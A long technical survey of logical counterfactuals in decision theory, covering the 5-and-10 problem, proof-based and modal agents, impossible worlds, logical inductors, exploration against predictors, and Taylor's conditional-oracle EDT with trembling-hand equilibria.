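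In a model where PA is "inconsistent", PA "proves" everything, including the first sentence the agent checks, so the agent takes the $5. It also gets $5, because the payoff rule still holds. The agent gets $5 in every model where it takes the $5, so the conditional probability of getting $5 is exactly 1 however one distributes probability over the models, as one would want from a logical counterfactual. This depends on the agent considering the $5 first. If it considered the $10 first, PA could verify the proof the agent finds and would therefore refute the statement that the agent takes the $5. Some versions prevent this with a "chicken rule", which makes the agent take any action that PA proves it won't take.

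The method fails for an ordinary program because every finite calculation has the same result in nonstandard models as in the ordinary numbers. The models can differ only on statements that no finite calculation settles, such as "there is no proof of 0 = 1". Modal UDT's choice of the $10 depends on a statement of this kind, because no finite search can confirm that a proof doesn't exist. But if A() halts and returns 5, it returns 5 in every model of PA. A version of modal UDT that searched only proofs of up to a billion symbols would also halt, so PA would prove which action it takes.

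*Third-person counterfactuals* gives a definition that at least makes this failure visible. An action leads to an outcome if PA proves "if the agent takes this action, this outcome follows" and doesn't prove that the agent won't take the action. If an agent always takes the third of three actions, it takes neither of the others in any model of PA, and the definition returns the error "not enough counterfactuals". Soares and Fallenstein had shown that a plain proof search could recommend "Med" to a program hard-wired to return "Low", and this definition avoids that mistake by giving no answer. *Third-person counterfactuals* calls an error reasonable here, because the description of such an agent doesn't settle which parts of the universe would change with its output. The definition returns a different error when an action's outcome varies between models. If every action leads to exactly one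 outcome, modal UDT provably picks the action with the best outcome.

But the definition can also give a wrong answer without any error. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two actions. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 would pay 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, it seems obvious that action 1 would pay 10. But suppose the agent takes action 1. Then:

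1. PA proves that action 1 would pay 10, since the agent takes action 1 only in that case.
2. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA therefore proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent PA could prove this. So PA is inconsistent, and the payoff is 0.

This whole argument works within PA, so PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. PA doesn't refute that the agent takes action 1, so the definition in *Third-person counterfactuals* gives no error and counts the agent's choice as the best.

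This agent takes action 1 only in models where PA is "inconsistent", and the payoff depends on whether PA is "inconsistent". The example also counts against Garrabrant's conjecture that a short proof of "if φ, then ψ" indicates a genuine counterfactual. This proof is short, and I see no step that an agent could reject, but its conclusion still looks wrong as a guide to action.

### Impossible worlds

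The remaining option is to deny that exactly one of φ and not-φ is true. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, review models in which an agent can consider logically impossible worlds. An impossible world is a list of sentences, and a sentence is true there if it is on the list. The list may include both φ and not-φ, or neither. Probabilities still add up over worlds, but P(φ) and P(not-φ) no longer have to add up to 1, so a refuted statement can have any probability.

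Without further restrictions, this is far too permissive, because it allows any assignment of probabilities to sentences, however absurd. Given a number between 0 and 1 for each sentence, we can build a random world by including each sentence independently with that probability, and the resulting distribution matches all the given numbers. Halpern and Pucella show similarly that if the impossible worlds are unrestricted, no special laws of knowledge remain, and an agent can know "p and q" without knowing p. In the banknote example, a world could contain "A() returns 10", "the payoff is whatever A() returns" and "the payoff is 0".

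If we try to fix this by requiring impossible worlds to obey simple inferences, they must also obey whole proofs, because a proof is a chain of simple inferences. A world that contains both φ and the axioms that refute it must therefore either break a rule at some step or contain a contradiction. The prior then has to specify where logic fails, just as it previously had to specify which axiom fails. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring complain that some existing proposals replace logical omniscience with another idealisation, while others give up logical competence altogether.

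Schwarz doubts that impossible worlds help much with ordinary logical ignorance. Someone who overlooks a chess move usually has all the relevant information but hasn't put it into a usable form, and a list of impossible worlds doesn't explain that. This seems right about ignorance, but it matters less for logical counterfactuals, because an agent may know which banknote it will take and still need to suppose that it takes the other.

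Many philosophers would reject the project. Williamson explains in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that the orthodox view, like Stalnaker's account, makes every counterpossible true. Whales presumably could not have been fish, so it is true both that they would behave differently if they were fish and that they would behave the same. Similarly, if a deterministic agent takes the $5, it is true both that it would get $10 if it took the $10 and that it would get nothing, so these counterfactuals can't help it choose. Philosophers who reject the orthodox view often rank impossible worlds by their similarity to the actual one, and let the context of the conversation determine which similarities count. A program choosing between banknotes has no such context, so its designer would have to supply the ranking.

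There is also a practical argument for giving weight to impossible cases. In *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, Demski (2015) imagines that Omega, a reliable predictor of people, offers Sandy favourable bets on remote digits of pi. Neither can predict the digits. Omega can't force Sandy to pay, so it offers a bet only if it predicts that Sandy would pay after losing. Once Sandy has lost and seen a proof of the digit, the case in which Sandy wins is logically impossible. If Sandy gives that case no weight, paying looks like a pure loss and Sandy refuses. Omega foresees this and never offers the bet. Sandy would do better by continuing to give weight to the impossible case.

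Demski's sketch of a suitable prior treats the consistency check as if its results were random. A set of sentences might have a 1/4 chance of failing the check at the first step, 1/8 at the second and so on, for a total of 1/2. Inconsistent sets then get positive real probabilities, so infinitesimals aren't needed. The agent chooses a policy that covers every possible series of results and never updates the prior on those results. Demski expected any such model of consistency to be very rough. He also raised the objection that Omega already uses some notion of counterfactual when it predicts whether Sandy would pay, and might be forcing that notion on Sandy.

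### Two priors, opposite choices

Even if one of these methods assigns a positive probability to taking the $10, the agent still needs a reason to use the sane distribution for the banknotes rather than the spurious one. Let s be the share of that probability that goes to cases where taking the $10 yields $10, and let the rest go to cases where it yields nothing. Taking the $10 then has an expected value of $10 × s, so the agent takes it only if s is above 1/2.

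Demski's *CDT=EDT=UDT* finds the same freedom in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A perfect predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take just that box after seeing it full. The agent therefore never actually takes both boxes after seeing the large one full, and its estimate of what would happen if it did "can be anything". Demski notes that the designer of an agent based on a logical inductor could make the agent take one box or both by choosing the inductor's initial beliefs.

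Demski also suggests a possible source of evidence. The agent can calculate what its program would do on seeing a full box, and can observe that the large box is empty in rounds where the program would take both boxes. This gives the agent information about the consequences of an action it never takes. But he had no working algorithm for learning from it, and he no longer endorses the direction the post advocates.

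For the plain 5-and-10 problem, a simpler way to fix s is to keep the rule that the payoff is whatever A() returns. The refutation of "A() returns 10" uses the definition of A() and some arithmetic, but not this rule. The agent can therefore doubt the definition of A() while giving the payoff rule probability exactly 1. "A() returns 10 and the payoff is 0" then has probability exactly 0, so s must be 1 and the agent takes the $10. This excludes the spurious distribution for a good reason, since that distribution gets the value of the $10 wrong only by changing the rules of the problem.

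The payoff rule is enough here because it refers directly to A() and needs almost no calculation. If working out the payoff takes a lot of arithmetic, the arithmetic has to survive as well. One could insist that only the definition of A() may fail, but even this doesn't settle Newcomb's problem. Take again the predictor that runs the agent's own code, which in fact takes both boxes. Let A() be the agent's choice and B() the result of the predictor's run. Here are two ways to write the axioms:

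| | Separate definitions | Linked definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A() is what the code returns | A() is what the code returns |
| Predictor | B() is what the code returns | B() is what A() returns |
| If A() took one box, B() would be | Both boxes | One box |
| Payoff for taking one box | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The two sets of axioms are logically equivalent, so they have the same theorems. But if only the first axiom may fail, they give different counterfactuals. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 in both versions, because the code takes both boxes and the predictor knows it. An agent unsure which version to use would take one box if it gave the linked version a weight of more than 1/1000. The payoff table holds in both versions, so it can't determine that weight, which depends on whether the predictor's calculation counts as the agent's own decision or as a separate fact about the world.

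## Can beliefs that are still uncertain about logic supply the distribution?

A reasoner that has not yet found the refutation of "A() returns 10" can give that statement a positive probability without contradicting anything it has proved. Let P₁, P₂, P₃, … be the beliefs of a reasoner that proves more theorems every day. For a false statement φ, one could take the limit of its conditional probabilities as the days go by:

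P(ψ | φ) = limit of Pₙ(φ & ψ) / Pₙ(φ) as n grows.

This would be one way to build a hyperreal distribution. The sequence P₁(φ), P₂(φ), P₃(φ), … stands for a hyperreal number, and if the ratios converge, their limit is the standard part of the hyperreal ratio.

The trouble is that the reasoner eventually finds the refutation. Suppose it does so on day t and gives φ probability zero from then on. Only finitely many terms of the sequence are positive, and a free ultrafilter never counts a finite set of positions as large, so the hyperreal is exactly zero and the ratio is 0/0 again. The outcome depends on how the reasoner treats φ after refuting it:

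| Probability of φ after day t | Hyperreal probability of φ |
|---|---|
| Always zero | Zero |
| Zero on even days, positive on odd days | Zero or positive, depending on the ultrafilter |
| Always positive, but shrinking towards zero | A positive infinitesimal |

The construction therefore needs a reasoner that keeps giving a little probability to statements it has already refuted. On any day that it gives a refuted statement φ positive probability, it must also give some theorem a probability slightly below 1, since certainty about every theorem would force the probability of φ to zero.

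### How a logical inductor works

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-developed model of a reasoner that improves its beliefs about logic. In this model, probabilities are prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A slow theorem prover publishes more theorems each day. Traders are programs that read the day's prices and place orders, and the market has to buy and sell at its listed prices.

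Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the prover publishes the theorem, each new share earns the trader 50 cents, so its winnings grow forever although it risked only a limited sum. Garrabrant and colleagues call this exploiting the market. To define it exactly, they calculate what the trader's holdings are worth each day under every assignment of true and false that Boolean algebra allows, given the theorems published by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

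A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit, where "efficient" means that the trader's computing time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise no price would be stable for a sentence such as "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents", since traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price.

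Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists, though it is far too slow to use. Its prices converge to a coherent probability distribution that gives every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. It also learns patterns before it can prove them. For example, if the distant digits of pi are hard to predict, it learns to give about 10% to each claim that the nth digit is a 7. If an efficient program can list refutable sentences ψ₁, ψ₂, and so on, then Pₙ(ψₙ), the price of ψₙ on day n, tends to zero, even if refuting ψₙ takes vastly longer than n days. So if a series of agents always take the $5, the inductor's price for "today's agent takes the $10" will be near zero long before anyone has run today's agent.

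### What happens to the price of a refuted sentence

The logical induction criterion allows a logical inductor to keep the probability of φ above zero after refuting φ, but doesn't require it to.

A logical inductor may price φ at exactly zero. If we reset the price of φ to zero from day t onwards in any logical inductor, a share in φ then costs nothing and is worth nothing, so no trader gains by buying or selling it. Any trader that exploited the new market could therefore have exploited the old one by making the same trades in everything else.

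If the price stays positive, it has to shrink very quickly. From day t, a trader can sell 2ⁿ shares in φ on day n without risk, because it will never have to pay out on them. If the price is at least 1/2ⁿ on infinitely many days, the trader makes at least $1 on each of those days and exploits the market. The same argument works for 2^(n²) shares, or any other number that an efficient trader can order. But traders cannot exploit a positive price that shrinks faster than they can enlarge their orders, because their total profit from it stays bounded. Such a price gives the positive infinitesimal that Demski's proposal requires.

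This argument does not constrain the ratio of the price of "φ and ψ" to the price of φ. The ratio could be a third, or 99%, or fluctuate forever, and the possible profits would be just as negligible. So an inductor can supply an infinitesimal probability for "the agent takes the $10", but the resulting conditional expectation can be anything from $0 to $10, or fail to converge.

The theorems about conditional probability in *Logical Induction* don't fill this gap. The paper defines P(φ | ψ) as 1 whenever ψ has price zero, so "the agent gets $10" and "the agent gets nothing" are both certain conditional on such a ψ. It also proves that the prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. This is a strong guarantee when ψ is consistent with the theory. When ψ is refutable, no assignment of true and false is consistent with both ψ and the prover's output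 once that output includes the refutation. There is then no assignment in which a trader's holdings could grow without limit, so any set of prices, however absurd, counts as a logical inductor.

Nobody seems to have published a hyperreal distribution built from an inductor in this way. The nearest published construction gets its counterfactuals from one earlier stage of the inductor instead of taking a limit.

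Conditional prices are easy to manipulate even before a sentence is refuted. If "the agent takes the $10" costs a tenth of a cent, then "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" should cost at most a tenth of a cent. A trader can move the conditional probability of getting nothing from 0 to 1 by raising the second price by that amount. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) calls a version of this trick the "futarchy hack", after the proposal to govern by prediction markets. Its agent compares several hypotheses about how its actions affect its payoff, and tests each one against the market's conditional expectations. To limit the damage, the post multiplies each discrepancy by the probability of the condition. A conditional expectation that is $10 too low then counts for only one cent if its condition has probability 0.001. This stops a bad conditional from ruling out a good hypothesis, but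 it also means that a hypothesis the agent never acts on passes the test almost automatically, whatever it predicts.

The 5-and-10 problem has a simpler fix. A comment on *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that a logical inductor handles the problem if its probabilities obey Boolean algebra every day and it gives probability 1 to everything already proved. This amounts to holding the payoff rule fixed while treating the definition of A() as uncertain, and it also stops working when an action's consequences are hard to prove.

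### Exploration and predictors

Exploration is a way to try to get the ratio from experience. If the agent takes every action now and then, traders who bet on false conditionals lose money, and the conditional prices improve. To keep supplying the market with evidence, the agent has to explore infinitely often. If it explores with probability 1/n on day n, it can expect about 14 explorations in the first million days, and the expected total grows without limit. If it explores with probability 1/2ⁿ, it can expect only one exploration ever. An exploration rate that shrinks slowly therefore gives both an infinitesimal probability and a continuing supply of evidence.

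But the evidence is about the wrong thing. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* observes that an exploring agent can take an action for two reasons, either because the action looks best or because the exploration rule told it to. Other agents may be able to predict the first kind of action but not the second. Consider a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the predictor has slightly less computing power than the agent. Its prediction is yesterday's price for "the agent takes one box":

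Payoff = $1,000,000 × yesterday's price + $1,000 if the agent takes both boxes.

Suppose the agent nearly always takes one box. Yesterday's price is then close to 1, even in rounds when the agent explores, because the predictor can't tell which rounds those are. So the agent gets about $1,000,000 when it takes one box and about $1,001,000 when it explores by taking both. It concludes that taking both is better and starts to do so regularly. The predictor learns this, and the agent ends up with little more than $1,000 a round. Making the exploration rate infinitesimal doesn't help, because the $1,000 advantage from exploring is the same at every small rate.

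Against a much stronger predictor, which can also foresee the exploration, the agent learns to take one box. An agent that relies on exploration can therefore make opposite choices in the same problem, depending on how well the predictor can predict its random number generator. Exploration therefore seems a poor basis for a theory of what would have happened.

### Exploring early

In *Predictable Exploration* (2017), Demski proposed making exploration predictable, so that the agent learns what happens when others expect it to take an action. But the agent can then predict its own exploration too. On a round when it knows it won't explore into two-boxing, it must again condition on an event with almost no probability. To avoid this, Demski has the agent on day n use the market's beliefs from an earlier day k. On day k the agent was still unsure what it would do, while a predictor on day n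 − 1 already knows.

*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018) works this out for Agent Simulates Predictor. Whether the agent explores depends on the prices of day k. If it is going to explore by taking both boxes, the predictor knows this by day n − 1 and doesn't put in the million. Judged from day k, taking both boxes is therefore worth about $1,000, so the agent takes only one.

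The drawback is that the agent uses old information to reason about the action it doesn't take. The post shows this by adding $1,000,000 to the payoff for taking both boxes if a certain sentence X is true. The agent learns by day n whether X is true, but the predictor on day n − 1 and the market on day k both still give X probability 1/2. The agent should take both boxes exactly when X is true, and if it does this, the predictor gives one-boxing probability 1/2.

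Suppose the agent learns that X is false. Taking one box is worth $500,000. The day-k estimate for taking both is $1,000 plus half of the extra million, or $501,000. The agent therefore takes both boxes, even though it knows it won't get the extra million.

The post's repair combines the two days:

Pₙ(φ | ψ) = sum over y of Pₖ(φ | ψ & Y = y) × Pₙ(Y = y).

Here Y is information that is independent of the action ψ according to the beliefs of day k. In the example, Y is the truth value of X. The agent keeps its old uncertainty about its own action but uses its current knowledge of X, and the estimate for taking both boxes drops to $1,000.

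This is perhaps the most concrete published attempt to build logical counterfactuals from an inductor, but the article now opens with a warning that it has major flaws. Its author found that the theorem and examples need a different condition on Y from the one stated, and that the results depend heavily on which facts are carried forward. The agent must also be given a suitable k. In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski had similarly wanted agents to decide at the earliest stage where they can do so sensibly, and admitted that it was unclear what "sensibly" should mean.

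*An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes a test for the remaining difficulty. An agent receives a prior that accurately describes its own behaviour and an observation that may reveal whether it is about to explore. It must output a distribution over payoffs for each action. The environment then usually carries out the action with the highest expected payoff, but occasionally carries out an exploratory one. A good agent earns a high payoff and accurately predicts the results of the action carried out.

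One simple agent ignores the observation and conditions on the prior. Exploration keeps all its conditionals defined, but the agent loses any other information in the observation. An agent that updates on the observation uses all the information, but may learn that it isn't exploring, and then some actions have probability zero. The post offers no agent that avoids both problems. The scoring also checks accuracy only for the action taken. An agent that takes the $5 and wrongly expects nothing from the $10 therefore gets no accuracy penalty on that round, and its low payoff is the only sign of the mistake.

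One commenter on the post called exploration a hack and thought a good theory should rely only on the uncertainty an agent naturally has while it is still thinking. The author agreed, but was happy to use exploration for now because the question of counterfactuals seemed separate. The commenter also distinguished exploring to learn something useful for later rounds, which makes sense, from exploring in a single round merely to make a conditional well defined.

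### Proof lengths instead of ratios

Alex Appel's *Counterfactual Induction* avoids dividing one tiny probability by another. Appel argues that people work out what a lumber shortage in Estonia would do to pencil prices by imagining the shortage and asking what follows, not by dividing the probability of both events by the probability of the shortage. This is close to Popper's reason for taking conditional probability as basic, but Appel bases the conditional values on the lengths of proofs.

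Roughly, the value of φ supposing A is at most

(length of the shortest contradiction from A and φ together) / (length of the shortest contradiction from A alone).

Suppose A contains the usual axioms, the payoff rule and the false statement "A() returns 10", and that the shortest proof of a contradiction takes a million steps because it has to trace the whole program. Adding "the payoff is 0" contradicts the payoff rule in perhaps ten steps, so that sentence gets a value of at most 10/1,000,000, and the payoff that follows from the rule gets a higher value.

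To stop traders from exploiting the resulting market, Appel needs further conditions, for instance that the values of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. The values still can't always be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and proof lengths give each event a value of 1/2. Under any probability distribution, shares in all four cost $1 in total, so a trader can buy $2 worth of shares for $1 and do so again every day. Appel therefore replaces probabilities with "valuations", in which the value of "one of these events happens" can be less than the sum of the events' separate values. Appel had not managed to show that all the conditions are consistent.

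Unlike Popper functions and hyperreal probabilities, valuations don't have to obey the addition rule, so counterfactual induction is an alternative to Demski's proposal, not an implementation of it. Counterfactual induction also has the same weakness as the conjecture it is based on. In the earlier example of an agent whose payoff depends on whether arithmetic is consistent, there is a short proof that the better action yields nothing.

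### Going back to ignorance

The logically ignorant prior that Demski sketched for Sandy's bets on pi gives false statements ordinary positive probabilities, so it doesn't need a sequence of beliefs. A reasoner that keeps improving its estimates will change its mind about which policy was best in advance. An agent that can modify itself would want to prevent this by freezing its estimates, but it can't just stop doing mathematics. Demski's compromise freezes only the prior and treats each consistency check as an observation, so the agent's actions can still depend on every proof it finds.

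The quality of the conditionals depends on how the prior models the checks. If it treats them as independent coin flips, a theory containing "A() returns 10", the payoff rule and "the payoff is 0" may pass as easily as one with the correct payoff. Demski thought that a more realistic prior might make larger sets of sentences more likely to fail, and that ideally it would learn regularities in logic. He also recognized that the method is circular, because facts about consistency are logical facts, so it needs a good distribution over logic to produce one.

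A more recent post, *Operationalizing FDT* (2026), tries to make functional decision theory more precise, which requires knowing which logical facts depend on which. An agent can't read these dependences off its current beliefs once it knows the facts, because a sentence with probability 1 no longer varies with anything. The post therefore suggests keeping the inductor but rewinding it to a day before the agent knew the facts, or finding some other way to erase the relevant arguments. It gives no specific method for this and leaves open how an agent could forget a logical fact without also forgetting how that fact relates to others.

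An agent might work out on day 900 that it takes the $5, then compute a checksum on day 950 showing that the $10 bill is counterfeit. If it goes back to its beliefs from day 899, it can imagine taking the $10 but no longer knows that the bill is worthless. If it goes back only to day 949, it still knows which bill it takes. It needs to forget which bill it takes but remember that the $10 is counterfeit, which is what Y was supposed to achieve in *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*.

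There is also no guarantee about the inductor's prices on the chosen day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if all its prices are ruined on any finite number of days, for instance by setting every price on day 23 to zero. Unlike a Bayesian prior, an inductor's early beliefs don't already contain a plan for responding to every later observation. Garrabrant gave this as a reason why nobody knew how to combine updateless decision theory with logical induction.

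### The Scary Door problem

All these methods at some point rely on beliefs that the agent will never test. Experience usually corrects a bad prior, but Demski's Scary Door problem shows why an agent may be right not to seek that experience. According to the agent's prior, doors of a certain red colour may conceal monsters that will destroy the universe if disturbed. The agent can learn little about whether they do without opening one. If the doors are safe, opening one would sometimes be useful.

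An agent that explores with probability 1/1,000 at each encounter has a better than 99% chance of opening a red door within 5,000 encounters. This destroys the universe if there are monsters, and otherwise teaches the agent something useful. An agent that maximises expected utility by its own prior may never open a red door, so it may never learn that the doors are harmless, even if they all lead to broom cupboards.

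*Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* generalises the point. According to its author's summary, if the environment is at least minimally difficult and dangerous, an agent that explores enough to guarantee strong long-run performance also explores enough to get itself killed. The author would rather have a person or another trusted party do the exploring. A reader asked why the lesson wasn't to give up the long-run guarantee and settle for doing well according to the prior.

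The $10 bill seems different, because an agent can work out what it is worth without picking it up. A comment on *What would I do?* explains that people generally evaluate actions they never take by assuming that the world runs on simple rules and extrapolating. The universe could still be arranged to reward diving into a sewer, and a person who never dives into one would never find out.

An agent that opens the door with only infinitesimal probability avoids the danger but gets no evidence about what is behind it, so its estimate of the value of opening the door depends entirely on its prior. If the prior wrongly gives the monsters a 1% chance, the agent will walk past every red door and never see anything that corrects the mistake.

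## Does taking the limit of ever smaller random deviations give the right answers?

Jessica Taylor's conditional-oracle EDT (COEDT), the 2018 construction behind Demski's proposal, lets an agent judge the $10 bill correctly without exploring. The agent consults an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could reliably answer. COEDT relies on ever smaller deviations, which come from the oracle's random errors.

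### Why the agent needs an oracle

An EDT agent that models the whole world has to model itself, because the world contains the agent. If it does this by running its own program, that run has to model itself too, and the calculation never ends. A CDT agent can avoid this loop in problems without predictors or copies. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* points out that a CDT agent's counterfactuals set the action directly, so the agent can ignore what its own program would output in them.

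A reflective oracle gives EDT another solution. It answers questions such as "is this program more likely than not to output 1?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. A program could ask that question about itself and then do the opposite. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that this creates no contradiction, because the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold, here one half. The oracle answers yes half the time for this program, so the program outputs 1 half the time.

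Reflective oracles are less powerful than they sound. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that an ordinary program can approximate a reflective oracle ever more closely, although the program can't determine how close its approximation is. It follows that reflective oracles can't be used to determine which programs halt.

These oracles don't solve the 5-and-10 problem either. Taylor expected that asking one for a conditional probability in the natural way would return an arbitrary answer whenever the condition has probability zero, so an agent that always takes the $5 could still be consistent with its own beliefs.

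### Conditional oracles

Taylor's construction starts with a finite set of programs that always halt and output 0 or 1. They can use random numbers and consult the oracle. A conditional oracle takes any four of these programs, m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂, and answers 1 (yes) or 0 (no) to the question:

Is P(m₁ = 1 | n₁ = 1) greater than P(m₂ = 1 | n₂ = 1)?

An oracle of this kind is a table with one answer for each question, so there are finitely many of them, and most are nonsense. A *conditional oracle distribution* Q gives each table a probability. Each time the programs run, they all consult the same table, drawn from Q. Q is *fully mixed* if every table has a positive probability, including the nonsensical ones.

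The next definition concerns correct answers. Q *weakly leads to* another distribution Q′ if tables drawn from Q′ correctly describe how the programs behave when they consult tables drawn from Q. To avoid dividing by zero, Taylor multiplies out the fractions. The answer has to be 1 if

P(m₁ = 1 & n₁ = 1) × P(n₂ = 1) > P(m₂ = 1 & n₂ = 1) × P(n₁ = 1),

and it has to be 0 if the left side is smaller. If the two sides are equal, any answer will do. When n₁ = 1 has probability zero, both sides are zero, so the oracle can say anything about it. This is the same gap that ordinary reflective oracles leave.

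Taylor addresses this with limits. Q *leads to* Q′ if there are fully mixed distributions Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, … that converge to Q, where each Qₖ weakly leads to some Q′ₖ and the Q′ₖ converge to Q′. This takes the closure of the "weakly leads to" relation over fully mixed distributions. If Q leads to several distributions in this way, it also leads to any mixture of them. Q is *reflective* if it leads to itself. The answers about an untaken action must then be limits of correct answers about agents that sometimes take it.

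### Why the agent takes the $10

The COEDT agent asks the oracle one question and acts on the answer. It asks whether a good outcome is more likely given that it takes the $10 than given that it takes the $5. Let utility be 1 for getting $10 and 0 for getting $5, and let δ be the probability, under Q, that the agent takes the $10. The oracle has to say "take the $10" if

δ × (1 − δ) > 0 × δ.

This holds for every δ strictly between 0 and 1. At δ = 0 or δ = 1, the inequality becomes 0 > 0, which is false, so the weak condition requires nothing.

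| Chance of taking the $10 under Q | What Q weakly leads to | What Q leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything | Always the $10 |
| Between 0 and 1 | Always the $10 | Always the $10 |
| 1 | Anything | Always the $10 |

If Q is fully mixed, some tables recommend the $5 and others the $10, so δ is strictly between 0 and 1 and a correct oracle always recommends the $10. The limit is therefore also "always the $10", which gives the last column. An agent that always takes the $5 is self-consistent in the weak sense, but its distribution doesn't lead to itself, so that distribution isn't reflective. In every reflective distribution, the agent takes the $10 with probability 1 and never explores.

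This result would be empty if there were no reflective distributions. Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that there is always at least one. The theorem applies to a rule that assigns to each point of a closed, bounded, convex region a set of points in that region. If each set is nonempty and convex, and the graph of the rule is closed, then some point, called a fixed point, belongs to its own set. Here the points are distributions over the finitely many tables, and the rule assigns to Q the set of all distributions that Q leads to, so a fixed point is a reflective distribution.

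The mixtures make the sets convex, and Taylor added them for this purpose without knowing whether the proof needed them. Taking limits makes the graph closed, and it stays closed after the mixtures are added. The sets are also nonempty. Given any Q, we can blend in a share 1/k of some fully mixed distribution. Each blend weakly leads to at least one result, because we can fill in the required answers question by question. As k grows, some subsequence of these results converges, and Q leads to that subsequence's limit.

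A sequence of fully mixed distributions also represents a hyperreal distribution over tables, with the errors as infinitesimals. COEDT differs in one detail from Demski's version, which rounds conditional probabilities to real numbers. Taylor's oracle instead makes its comparisons at each step of the sequence, before taking the limit, so an infinitesimal advantage can decide what a COEDT agent does.

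### Three bills

The agent above can choose between only two actions. To handle more, Taylor splits the choice among several two-action agents. With a $5, a $10 and a $15 bill, one agent could take the $5 or pass control to a second agent, which chooses between the $10 and the $15. The first agent might expect the second to choose badly and so never pass control, which would leave the second with no reason to choose well. Taylor argues that the fully mixed distributions prevent this because they give the second agent some chance of being in control, and concludes that the agent takes the $15.

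Taylor later found a mistake in this reasoning and described it in a comment on the post. The two agents can settle on the $10. Here is a sequence of distributions that supports this, where ε is a small positive number that shrinks towards zero:

| First agent | Second agent picks | Payoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes control | $10 | $10 | 1 − ε − 2ε² |
| Takes the $5 | $15 | $5 | ε |
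| Passes control | $15 | $15 | ε² |
| Takes the $5 | $10 | $5 | ε² |

The second agent's program has an output whether or not the first agent passes control, and the second agent conditions on that output. Given that the second agent picks the $15, the first agent has almost certainly taken the $5 already, so the expected payoff is close to $5. Given that the second agent picks the $10, the expected payoff is close to $10, so it picks the $10. The first agent expects $5 if it takes the $5 and about $10 if it passes, so it passes. Both choices are correct at every step of the sequence, and in the limit the pair gets $10 with certainty.

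Taylor calls this an irrational threat. The first agent in effect threatens to throw away money if the second picks the best bill, and the threat works even though the probability of carrying it out is zero. An oracle that could compare all three bills in a single query would solve the problem in this example. But Taylor considers the flaw serious for problems where an agent makes several decisions in a row and for teams whose members all want the same thing, because the choices there really are separate.

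The threat is another spurious distribution, and it depends entirely on the relative sizes of the errors. COEDT avoids this problem when the agent chooses between two bills, because the payoff depends only on which bill the agent takes.

### Trembling hands

Taylor compared COEDT to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Some Nash equilibria are silly. Suppose a vault with a prize for both players opens only if each of them turns a key. If neither turns a key, neither can gain by turning one alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. To rule out such equilibria, Selten supposed that each player's hand may tremble, causing an unintended move. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in games with ever smaller trembles.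 The equilibrium in which neither player turns a key is not trembling-hand perfect, because if there is any chance that the other player turns their key, you should turn yours.

The idea of using trembles for oracles is older than COEDT. *MIRIx Stanford report*, about a workshop that Taylor and five others attended in May 2015, suggests adding a little noise to a reflective oracle's answers and letting the noise shrink. The workshop also tried to define an "evidential equilibrium", in which players maximise expected utility conditional on their own moves. The published definition was probably wrong, and so was its first replacement.

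COEDT agents also open the vault. Under any fully mixed distribution, a player has some chance of winning if it turns its key and none if it doesn't. The chance may be infinitesimal, but the oracle compares the two options before rounding, so it has to recommend turning the key.

Selten's players tremble independently, whereas errors in COEDT can be correlated because all the programs consult the same table. Independent errors would remove the threat in the example with three bills, because the first agent would be no more likely to take the $5 when the second picks the $15. The second agent would then pick the $15. But requiring independence would also remove the main attraction of EDT in games, which is that an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents do.

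### Games between COEDT agents

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 for a lone defector), two players who run the same program and ask the oracle exactly the same question read the same line of the same table. Their moves always match, so they cooperate. If their questions differ, the errors determine what they do, even though the game is symmetric.

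Suppose both players almost always cooperate, but by mistake they both defect with probability ε and each defects alone with probability ε². If one player defects, the other almost certainly has too, so defecting is worth about 1 and cooperating about 2, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. If ε and ε² are swapped, a player who defects has almost certainly done so alone and gets about 3, so this sequence of deviations doesn't support cooperation. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and independent errors are enough to support it.

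The equilibria are easiest to describe when every combination of moves has an ordinary positive probability. Each player's expected payoff must then be the same conditional on each of its moves. If one move were better, a correct oracle would always recommend it, and the other moves would have probability zero. These equilibria can give lower payoffs than the best shared policy. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. In one version, the best shared policy is for each to go straight 10% of the time, which gives both an average payoff of 4.05. This isn't an equilibrium, because a player expects more conditional on going straight. There is instead a line of equilibria in which both average 4.

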